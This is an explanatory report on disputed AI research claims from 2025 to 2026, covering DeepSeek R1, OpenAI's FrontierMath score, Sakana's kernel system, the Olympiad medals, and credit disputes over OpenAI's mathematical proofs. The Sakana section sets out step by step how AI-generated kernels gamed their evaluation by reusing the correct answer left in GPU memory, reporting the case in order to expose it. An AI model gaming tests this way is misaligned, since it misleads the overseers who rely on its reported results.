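In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a language model designed for mathematics, programming and other tasks that need step-by-step reasoning. The company let anyone download the weights and described the training in a preprint. It trained R1 mainly through reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct final answers instead of giving it human examples of reasoning to imitate. *Nature* published a revised version of the preprint that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

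DeepSeek's R1 was apparently the first major language model to go through peer review. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a report by *Nature*'s news staff reprinted in *Scientific American*, says that DeepSeek responded to reviewers' comments by toning down language that made the model sound human and clarifying technical details, including what kinds of data it had trained the model on and how safe the model was.

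DeepSeek first disclosed the cost of training R1, $294,000, in the supplement. That figure leaves out about $6 million that the company had spent on R1's base model. Scientific American explains this in its article but says in the subheading that DeepSeek made the model for $300,000. Reviewers can ask a company for such a figure but can't easily audit it.

The most contentious question was whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, as some OpenAI researchers suspected, according to press reports in January. Copying a rival's reasoning would have undermined the paper's claim about reinforcement learning. DeepSeek told the reviewers, in exchanges that *Nature* released with the paper, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models. It conceded that the base model had learned from web pages, some of which would have contained AI-generated text.

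DeepSeek didn't publish its training data, so the reviewers largely had to trust its denial that it had relied on OpenAI's outputs. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure the denial was true. He found it plausible because other labs' results with DeepSeek's method suggested that the method could work without those outputs. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, considered the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

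A researcher in AI governance was less satisfied and published a critique in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*. In a later blog post, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, the critic complains that the main text has only one sentence on the origin of the training data, saying it all came from the internet. The 83-page supplement reports how many mathematics problems and how much code DeepSeek used, but according to the critic, it doesn't say exactly where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected it, or whether it raised bias or copyright problems.

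The post calls the safety evaluation "very thorough" but objects that it used only fixed tests, whereas malicious users adapt their attacks. It also faults the paper for not discussing who is responsible if R1 produces harmful content, but that is a legal and political question that a research paper shouldn't be expected to settle. The complaint about data is much stronger, since without knowing the training data, nobody can repeat the training or rule out that R1 had already seen the test questions.

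Even so, outsiders could examine R1 much more closely than AlphaFold 3. They could download the finished model eight months before the reviewed paper came out and test it on anything they liked, with no daily limit.

### The wait for a reviewed paper

Google DeepMind published the methods behind AlphaProof, its theorem-proving system, in a journal more than a year after announcing the system's results. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, told Scientific American that commercial interest in AI proofs leads people to "retreat behind closed doors". The delay mattered most to researchers who wanted to build a similar system. They now have access to the methods.

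DeepMind's own choices and the journal's review may each have caused some of that delay. DeepSeek posted a preprint in the same month that it released R1, so its readers did not have a similar wait.

Requiring companies to get a paper through peer review before announcing a result would not have prevented the problems with AlphaFold 3 or the A-Lab, since both papers had passed review. It would have delayed R1 by eight months and kept other laboratories from trying DeepSeek's method in the meantime. Their attempts were Tunstall's best reason to believe what the company had told its reviewers.

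## Company announcements of 2024 and 2025 that outsiders questioned or corrected

Between December 2024 and October 2025, AI companies announced four results that outsiders soon questioned, three from OpenAI and one from the Japanese company Sakana AI. None had first been published in a journal. Two of the claims were discredited within days. The other two, a test score and a medal in a mathematics contest, led to longer arguments, mostly about how OpenAI had obtained the results and who had checked them.

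### OpenAI's score on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The research organization Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024. Epoch hired mathematicians to write the problems and kept nearly all of them private so that AI companies could not train models on them. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of the problems.

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI presented a new model, o3. Mark Chen, who led its research, said o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's math benchmark, when allowed to use a great deal of computing power on each problem. OpenAI had run the test itself, and Epoch had not verified the score.

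On the same day, Epoch revised its FrontierMath paper to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. Few people noticed until January 2025, when an Epoch contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had never heard about the funding. Epoch had told the mathematicians not to email the problems or put them in shared online editors, for fear of leaks, but OpenAI had most of the problems and their solutions.

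Epoch explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the solutions except those to a planned set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. Epoch asked before introducing the test in November, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before announcing o3. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. The contract only partly excused Epoch, because it had always allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an unnamed AI company was paying.

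If OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions to FrontierMath, the model's score would have meant very little. Epoch had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't do so. An OpenAI researcher said that the company had neither trained on FrontierMath nor used it to guide o3's development. Using a test to guide development can also raise a model's score, because a company can try many versions on the problems and keep whichever does best.

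Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen. Besiroglu had written as if Epoch already had a set of such problems, but it was still preparing one.

### Why 25% and 10% are hard to compare

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. On April 18, Epoch reported that the model had scored about 10% on FrontierMath, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. At least two things, and probably a third, had changed since December, so the score does not by itself show that OpenAI had exaggerated.

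The o3 model that OpenAI released was different from the one the ARC Prize Foundation had tested before the release. The foundation said that every publicly available version used less computing power. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said on a livestream that the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more useful in general.

Epoch, quoted by BusinessGhana, said OpenAI may also have used a November set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a February set of 290. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180 and o3 failed every added problem, its score would drop to about 16%, so even then the new problems alone would not explain a fall to 10%.

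The third difference was probably in how OpenAI and Epoch ran the model. Companies run a model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools such as a programming language and limits how long it can work. Epoch suspected that OpenAI had used a better scaffold or allowed more computing time. Results for a smaller model, o3-mini, had already shown a similar gap. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's score of 32% for that model with Epoch's 11%. Epoch said it lacked "full insight" into OpenAI's methods, so it could not tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

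OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that roughly matched Epoch's, so the company hadn't hidden that o3 did worse with less computing power. But the higher figure got the attention, and people who later paid for o3 couldn't get the model or settings that produced it.

Both scores also relied on a faulty test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch released a new version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, including some it had added after o3's release. Keeping problems private prevents models from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing wrong answers.

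### Sakana's program that skipped the work

On February 20, 2025, Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write kernels for Nvidia's chips, test them and repeatedly improve the best ones. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on the graphics chips that run AI models. Faster kernels save a lot of money, but few people can write them well. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), Sakana claimed that the system's kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary operations in PyTorch, a standard programming library for AI.

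The technical paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), made more modest claims. On the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a public test, the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those 186. Only some operations improved by 50 times or more.

Before release, an evaluation program compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's. Lange and colleagues say they also checked their top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for code that exploited the test. Sakana published about 30,000 kernels, including failures, with their measured speeds.

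A user of X called main_horse ran one of the fastest kernels and found that it passed the check only if PyTorch had done the same calculation first. The kernel was apparently picking up PyTorch's answer from the chip's memory. Sakana's own description mentions only a "memory exploit", but the makers of KernelBench describe this kind of cheating in Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*. It works as follows:

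1. The evaluation program runs the PyTorch version, which writes the correct answer into a block of the chip's memory.

2. When the program no longer needs that block, PyTorch marks it as free but doesn't erase it.

3. The new kernel asks for an empty block to hold its output and gets the same one, with the correct answer still in it.

4. The kernel does little or none of the calculation and leaves the old numbers in place.

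5. The evaluation program reads the block, finds the correct answer and passes the kernel.

6. The program divides PyTorch's time by the kernel's time. If PyTorch took 10 milliseconds and the kernel took 0.1 because it skipped the work, the program records a speed-up of 100 times.

The evaluation organization METR had described the same problem six days before Sakana's announcement. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), it reported discarding one kernel that was "way too fast", probably because the kernel had reused memory containing the answer. Lange and colleagues cite METR's work but chose not to remove the KernelBench tasks that METR had found defective. Sakana had little time to act on METR's warning before the announcement.

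Simple arithmetic can also expose some false speed-ups. Stanford Scaling Intelligence gives the example of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. This takes about 137 billion operations, and Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most 990 trillion per second at the precision in question. A kernel that does the full calculation therefore needs at least about 0.14 milliseconds.

Sakana admitted the error by February 22. In a statement reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), it thanked main_horse, said the system had found a way to "cheat" and apologized. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said preliminary results put the real improvement closer to 10% to 100%, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarized by Techmeme. At the top of that range, the kernels ran about twice as fast.

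In September, the team published a revised paper with a stricter test, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times without the defective tasks.

The defects went well beyond memory reuse. One task ended with softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. The list contained only one number, so the answer was always 1, and a kernel that just output 1 appeared to be 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Another task multiplied a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which only requires scaling each row. KernelBench's PyTorch version did this inefficiently, which was the main reason the system's kernel looked 51 times as fast. Sakana's February paper had named diagonal matrix multiplication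 as one of its two examples of a speed-up above 50 times.

Sakana responded quickly and did much of the later debugging itself, but it left a confusing public record. The February paper is still available with its original date and headline figures, plus a paragraph about the exploit. The original announcement's web address now leads to the revised paper's abstract, which mentions neither the old claim nor the correction.

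### Two gold medals at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which high-school students write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. On July 19, 2025, the day of the closing ceremony, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Three former medalists working with OpenAI had graded the proofs independently and agreed on the scores.

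In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had achieved a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Google DeepMind's Thang Luong objected that only graders with the contest's official marking guidelines could award a medal. The grading mattered because the model would have earned silver with one point fewer. OpenAI posted the proofs online so anyone could check them, and the score has held up.

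DeepMind had arranged official grading. On July 21, it announced that a version of its Gemini model had also scored 35 points, and the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the result. But he said the organizers couldn't validate how the AI systems had worked, including how much computing power they had used or whether people had helped.

Official grading settled whether DeepMind's proofs were correct, but both companies' methods remained largely unknown. OpenAI said that its model had used no tools or internet access and that the company had not built it specifically for the contest. The second point mattered more than the medal, because a general-purpose model might do well at many other kinds of reasoning. In *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*, a discussion among Lean users that Asher (2025) started, one participant said he would happily believe it if OpenAI published a paper on its methods.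 Others asked how much computation and energy the model had used, and how much back-and-forth had preceded the final proofs. When DeepMind announced its result, a participant complained that it too had revealed little about its method.

The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any "self-reported AI competition performance results" whose methodology the company hadn't disclosed beforehand. He pointed out that human teams would also do much better if they had extra time, could discuss the problems and submitted only their best answer. A team that did badly could even withdraw without anyone knowing it had taken part. This is another form of the attempt-count problem, which a company can only deal with by committing to its rules before the contest.

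The companies also disagreed about when they were allowed to announce. Joseph Myers, a contest coordinator, wrote that the organizers had asked AI companies to wait until a week after the closing ceremony so that the students would get the attention. He said the jury and coordinators considered OpenAI's timing rude. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that an organizer had asked the company to wait only until the ceremony was over, and that it had done so. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said his company had respected the board's request to wait for official verification and for the students to be recognized.

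These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI wasn't part of the official arrangements for AI companies, so it may never have received the longer request. DeepMind said it had permission to go ahead after two days. According to Wolfram Cloud's *AI for Mathematics*, ByteDance announced an officially graded silver-medal score on July 23, and the start-up Harmonic waited until July 28. The organizers could have prevented most of this argument by publishing one date for everyone.

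A few days' delay had an obvious benefit for the students, and mathematicians lost nothing by waiting to hear that a machine could solve problems people had already solved. The case for announcing quickly was much weaker than it would be for a proof of an open problem.

### The Erdős problems that were already solved

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists them and records which are still open.

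In October 2025, OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős Problems website, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis called the episode embarrassing.

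OpenAI's researchers had understood what the model had done. One of them, Sébastien Bubeck, had earlier described a similar result accurately, praising GPT-5 for discovering that a problem on Bloom's list had been solved about 20 years before. An executive mistakenly presented a literature search as a mathematical discovery in a short post. Asking Bloom, or talking more carefully with the researchers, would have prevented the mistake.

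The search itself was useful because mathematical papers often use different terms for the same idea, and a solution can go unnoticed in an article about something else. Bloom could update his list, and other mathematicians could avoid spending months on a solved problem. OpenAI could have described the result truthfully and still had a good story.

The episode is weak evidence of what AI can do now. In April 2026, according to Wolfram Cloud, an amateur named Liam Price attracted wide attention for work with ChatGPT on a long-standing Erdős-type problem. By September, OpenAI was announcing new proofs for more than 100 open problems. Results on FrontierMath have changed just as much. At one point, Epoch AI counted 57% of its problems as solved by at least one model on at least one attempt. But even with better models, proofs still need to be checked against earlier work, as the dispute over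 OpenAI's ball-packing proof showed.

### How outsiders found out

Outsiders found Sakana's error within two days because the company had published the code. One sceptical user could run a kernel, change the order of the calculations and see the result. A longer internal review might have missed the flaw, since Sakana's team had already looked for exploits and found none in its top kernels. The company could have posted the kernels first and waited a week before advertising the speed-up.

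The Erdős claim was also easy to check, in this case because Weil was talking about problems on a public list and the person who kept the list was on X.

Nobody could have learned from OpenAI's 25% score on FrontierMath that the company had funded the benchmark, because the score would look the same whether or not the company had seen the solutions. The funding became known because OpenAI finally allowed Epoch to mention it and a contractor then complained publicly. Testing o3 took even longer because Epoch had to wait four months for the public model, which turned out to differ from the one OpenAI had tested.

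OpenAI could have disclosed the funding, its access to the solutions and the test settings in a few sentences when it announced the score, without delaying the announcement. This would not have proved that 25% was right, but readers would have known that the company was reporting its own result on a test it had paid for and largely owned.

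## OpenAI's mathematical proofs of May to September 2026

In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president announced solutions to Erdős problems without asking Thomas Bloom, who keeps the public list of them. In May 2026, before announcing that a model had settled one of Erdős's favorite problems, the company sent the proof to Bloom and other outside mathematicians, who checked it and wrote a paper explaining it. In August, OpenAI released ten more results with Lean proofs but much less outside review. In September, it published a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics three days after finding it. Nobody has confirmed an error in any of the main results, but all three 2026 releases led to complaints about credit.

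### The unit distance problem

The unit distance problem is to find, for any given number of dots on a sheet of paper, the largest possible number of pairs exactly an inch apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* explains it with nine dots. Spaced an inch apart in a line, they give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12.

In 1946 Erdős found that when there are many dots, a grid with much finer spacing gives more pairs an inch apart. If neighboring dots are a fifth of an inch apart, each dot away from the edges is an inch from 12 others instead of 4. Four of them are five steps away along its row or column. The other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, which is also an inch because 3² + 4² = 5². With the best spacing, n dots give about n^(1 + C/log log n) such pairs, where C is a constant. The C/log log n term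 shrinks toward zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, and most experts agreed.

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a Princeton mathematician, then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that value, multiplying the number of dots by a thousand gives each dot about 10% more partners, whatever the starting number. In Erdős's grids, this gain shrinks toward zero as the number of dots grows.

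The proof starts by treating each grid point as a complex number a + bi, with a and b whole numbers. The model replaced these numbers with the "whole numbers" of larger number systems, which form a grid in a space of many dimensions, and then projected that grid onto the plane. Two projected points are one unit apart whenever they differ by a number of absolute value 1, so the construction needs a system with very many such numbers. They come from ordinary primes such as 101, which can split into many factors in a larger system. Different combinations of these factors yield different numbers of absolute value 1. The model kept the primes fixed and used ever larger number systems, which algebraic number theorists already knew how to build, whereas Erdős had in effect used more and more primes in a single system.

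### Two weeks of private review

OpenAI had been testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. The model produced the argument in one go, and OpenAI's staff then improved the writing with Codex, the company's coding tool. During the roughly two weeks between the proof and the announcement, two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to check the proof because he knew the number theory it used. Litt wrote that it did not take him long to convince himself that the proof was correct.

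Litt and eight other mathematicians published their own account alongside the announcement. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete proof that is simpler and somewhat more general than the model's, followed by a comment from each mathematician. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". Victor Wang thought checking had gone smoothly because the argument fits into a few pages. He wrote that people might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a longer proof.

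The group also traced the proof's ideas to earlier work. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used small primes in a similar way, and three other number theorists had already built number systems that would have made the model's argument easier. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard complained that the model's paper did not properly cite this work. OpenAI's later releases drew the same complaint, but in May readers got the missing references on the same day as the proof. Supplying those references was probably the greatest benefit of the private review, since the proof was correct anyway.

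OpenAI picked the reviewers and quoted their praise in its announcement. This is less of a concern because the reviewers signed their names, some of them criticized the model's paper, and anyone else could read the proof. More seriously, they saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, so they could vouch for the theorem but not for OpenAI's account of how the model found it. OpenAI published how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computing power, but did not say in the announcement how many other Erdős problems the model had failed to solve. Wood warned that a single success does not show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong.

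The two weeks did very little harm to mathematics. Wood believed that the same experts could have found the counterexample in a similar amount of time, but nobody had a reason to bring them together, and no rival is known to have been close to finding it. Outsiders later checked the proof by machine. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes only two earlier theorems without proving them.

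### Ten results with Lean certificates

On August 1, OpenAI published work by an internal version of Astra, its next major model, that solved or made progress on ten problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the release included a 249-page manuscript, the model's narration of its reasoning, and a Lean certificate for each result, with no step left unproved. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens (the units of text the model generated) at roughly $2,000.

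noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that OpenAI had replaced May's group of readers with a certificate that anyone can re-run. A person still has to confirm the statement match, and OpenAI made that easier by listing the twelve main formal statements, so a specialist could start with those instead of the whole manuscript. The company labeled the files "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun.

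At least a few specialists received material in advance. Henry Yuen, who had proved a weaker version of one of the ten results in 2016, received a write-up of the new proof a couple of days before the release. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Yuen was busy and hadn't looked at it when the news came out. The reviewers of the May proof had more time and a much shorter proof to check.

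Most of the human checking therefore came afterward. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 reports that an audit project had gathered on the ten chapters. No confirmed error in a main result remained, but the reports vary considerably in depth, and three chapters had only one each. One reviewer of the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture wanted a major revision because several steps were too compressed to verify independently.

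The reviewers made mistakes too. One report included a mistaken objection to the chapter on quantum games. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The auditors withdrew the objection after they looked at the typeset page.

Later research supports some of the results more strongly than these reports do. One of OpenAI's theorems is that the closest vector problem, which concerns grids of points, is hard to solve even approximately. The mathematician Song soon proved a much stronger version. If the two papers define the problem in the same way, OpenAI's theorem follows from Song's, even if OpenAI's proof is flawed.

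There is less evidence for OpenAI's claims about Astra itself. The $2,000 figure excludes the cost of training the model and of the staff's work. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but he didn't say in that post how many. Within a day, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable had solved five of the ten problems with a generic prompt and no internet access. thezvi argued that OpenAI should have given its older model the same problems and a similar budget for comparison. Readers knew that the ten theorems were probably true, but without that comparison they had little basis for judging how much better Astra was than its predecessors.

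### The sphere-packing argument

Nobody knows how much of a high-dimensional space equal balls can fill, so mathematicians prove upper limits. One method, due to Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, turns any function that meets certain conditions into such a limit. OpenAI's proof established how strong this method's limits become as the number of dimensions grows, and it beat a long-standing record.

Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University admired the result but objected that the first idea OpenAI presented as new, on the second page, was not new. The idea was to rewrite the Cohn–Elkies functions with the Mellin transform, which breaks a function down into powers of its variable. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, says that this step already appears prominently in Section 5 of a paper he and Cohn posted in 2016.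 When he typed "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" into Google, their paper was the first result.

Miller wrote that OpenAI had not cited the paper at all. A blog post very hostile to OpenAI, flyingpenguin's *ThanksNOTgiving*, says that OpenAI cited it once, for a preliminary step. Citing the paper for that step would not credit its authors for another. OpenAI had meanwhile promised small updates to the manuscript, so the two accounts may describe different versions.

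Miller told Howlett that OpenAI was disregarding earlier work "in a deliberate way" and that this "points to research misconduct". In his written statement, he is less certain about the motive. He considers whether OpenAI was careless or its model can't trace its ideas to their sources, and says he would like to believe the second. OpenAI replied through Howlett that it was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". By August 16 it had not replied to Miller.

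### The non-sofic group

In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, like the moves of a Rubik's Cube. A group is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set of objects can approximate every finite part of its multiplication table as accurately as one likes. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and for more than 25 years nobody could find a group that wasn't sofic.

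According to HUN-REN (2026), the Hungarian research network that employs the mathematician Gábor Kun, OpenAI's proof builds on two earlier papers. In 2016 Kun studied networks that imitate a certain rigid kind of group and showed that, after negligible changes, they break up into separate pieces, each very well connected. In 2019 he and Andreas Thom showed that an imitation consisting of a single such piece strongly restricts any other group whose operations commute with the first. The later theorem needs one piece, but Kun's gives many. Astra found a way to match the pieces and extract a single suitable imitation. It then chose a second group that violates the restrictions, so the combined group can't be sofic.

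HUN-REN says that the manuscript names both papers as its main inputs. Howlett's article groups this proof with the sphere-packing one as failing to cite earlier ideas properly, but Fournier-Facio, the Cambridge mathematician it quotes, objected mainly to the announcement. OpenAI originally said that all ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", wording it later changed. This was defensible if read very literally, since nobody had previously constructed a non-sofic group. But most readers would count the 2019 theorem as progress, because it supplies a large part of OpenAI's proof.

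### Rediscovery, missing citation and plagiarism

Mathematicians often rediscover each other's ideas, and their colleagues usually forgive a missing citation once the later author adds it. The omission is a defect in the paper whatever caused it, but accusing someone of plagiarism means claiming that they took the idea from somebody else and passed it off as their own.

With an AI system, it is hard to tell which of these has happened. Wood observed in May that when a human fails to cite a related paper, colleagues assume the author didn't know about it. That assumption is harder to make about a language model, which has probably trained on the paper. But training on a paper doesn't prove that the model drew on it for a particular step. OpenAI, unlike outsiders, could search its training data for the 2016 paper and look for traces of it in the model's full reasoning.

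The sphere-packing case was at least a failure to credit the right step. Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI knew of Miller and Cohn's argument and hid it, so the evidence for plagiarism is weak. But people prepared the manuscript, a search would have taken them seconds, and Wood had warned them about this problem less than three months earlier. OpenAI accepted responsibility for the proofs' "correctness", which Lean had already checked, and should have accepted the same responsibility for the citations.

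### The race to Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have long asked whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, an event called a blow-up or singularity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. The official problem statement has four versions. A and B require a proof that the motion always stays smooth, while C and D require a proof that it can break down and allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

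Most experts leave the force out because they assume it makes no difference. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa saw that it might make the equations break down. About a year before the dispute, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up their approach with Alpöge, using Anthropic's models and OpenAI's Codex. Progress was slow for most of that year, though they improved several preliminary results and obtained a blow-up for the equations of a fluid seeping through a porous material. They didn't reach the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, until August.

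OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) and Buckmaster's public statement give most of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force |
| August 28 | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears a rumor that two Millennium Prize problems have fallen, and sets its model to work on the open ones |
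| September 3 | Buckmaster learns through Alpöge that word of their progress has reached OpenAI |
| September 5 | OpenAI's agents find a Navier–Stokes blow-up with a smooth force |
| September 6 | OpenAI completes the Lean check and discusses a joint release with Buckmaster |
| September 7 | Buckmaster and Alpöge release their results, and Buckmaster publishes his account |
| September 8 | OpenAI releases its proof |

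OpenAI divided its AI agents into groups and gave different groups different versions of the problem. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, a blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other Millennium problems, showed them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the best ideas from one group to another. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the tokens for all the attempted problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price.

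Buckmaster suspected that his own work had helped. Live Science quotes him as writing of the smooth-force approach, "Almost nobody else I know of was working on it." He asked OpenAI whether its model had had access to the Codex sessions containing his and Alpöge's drafts. *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough* (Wright, 2026) reports that he was told the model did not look up user data, but got no answer when he asked about training.

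They also disagreed about Alpöge, who has worked for Anthropic since 2024. Buckmaster describes their collaboration as purely personal. He says OpenAI suggested either that the pair publish their Euler result a day before OpenAI published its own, or that Buckmaster alone write up the Navier–Stokes result and credit OpenAI's model. When Buckmaster said he would go public, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck later apologized for the remark, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words". Bubeck also said he couldn't regard Alpöge as an independent academic once he learned that the pair had used Anthropic's models.

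Bubeck denies trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work, The Next Web reports. His account is partly compatible with Buckmaster's, because the paper Buckmaster says he was offered would have presented OpenAI's theorem, not the pair's. Even so, it would have recognized only one of two equal partners. OpenAI had an understandable reason not to share an unreleased proof with Alpöge, a competitor's employee. That is a reason to declare his employer prominently, but it doesn't change what he had proved by August 15.

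### What could have settled priority

In its announcement, OpenAI recognizes the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem, and Buckmaster doesn't claim that they solved Navier–Stokes first. It is still unclear whether their unpublished drafts influenced OpenAI's proof. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It adds that, "while unlikely", it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

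The use of a force is weak evidence of a leak, since versions C and D allow one and OpenAI says it assigned all four versions. OpenAI's Euler result, which needs no force, also suggests that its agents developed some ideas independently. But the pair's work affected OpenAI even if the denial is entirely true, because the rumor about it helped prompt OpenAI to start on September 1. Knowing that a problem has probably been solved is a strong reason to spend millions of dollars on it.

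OpenAI offered to show the pair all its prompts. Dated prompts would show when a person first suggested a force and whether anyone passed on a hint. The agents' 2.7 million messages would be more useful, because an investigator could search them for the first appearance of each key idea and see whether it came from a published paper. Neither record would show what the model had learned in training. To check that, someone independent would have to search the training data for the pair's drafts. According to Live Science, OpenAI has said Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. That assurance would cover the breakthrough of August 15 but not the earlier part of a year-long project.

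Thom, who co-authored the 2019 paper on sofic groups, had the same difficulty. He asked OpenAI about his private chats, and Sellke replied in one line that what he described had not happened. Notebookcheck reports that after reading the September caveat about de-identified data, Thom called that answer dishonest in hindsight. He thought the answer addressed only whether the system could open his chats while working on the proof. A useful denial would address direct access to the chats and training on them separately, with the dates each part covers.

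Buckmaster and Alpöge could have given themselves some protection by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of their proof in August. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. It reveals nothing about the file's contents, but anyone who later has the file can use it to check that the file existed when the code was published. This would have settled who had the Euler result first, though OpenAI already concedes that they did. It couldn't have shown whether OpenAI's model had learned from their drafts.

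Earlier notice might have helped more. OpenAI says it only later realized whose work the rumor was about. Buckmaster says he wrote to an OpenAI mathematician on September 3, two days before the agents finished, saying he had results in this area and would post them soon. The two sides could have agreed on release dates then, while neither had a Navier–Stokes proof to bargain with.

The race also left no time for the kind of review that OpenAI had arranged in May. Buckmaster had wanted to spend weeks turning the AI-written proofs into readable papers, but he released them early and apologized for their quality. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's announcement came only 12 hours later. Both sides supplied Lean proofs, so haste did little to harm correctness, but human readers got less help than they had with the unit distance proof. Showing a draft to reviewers would also have been risky,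 because each additional reader could have started another rumor.

Terence Tao wrote that the episode gives mathematicians a reason to stop sharing promising ideas, since a rumor can now set off a huge AI effort "before the original research project has time to reach its full potential". As Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026), Buckmaster and Alpöge continued their project and on November 20 released a proof, written with extensive AI help, that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations. Both proofs have versions a computer can check.

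## The release standards mathematicians proposed in 2026

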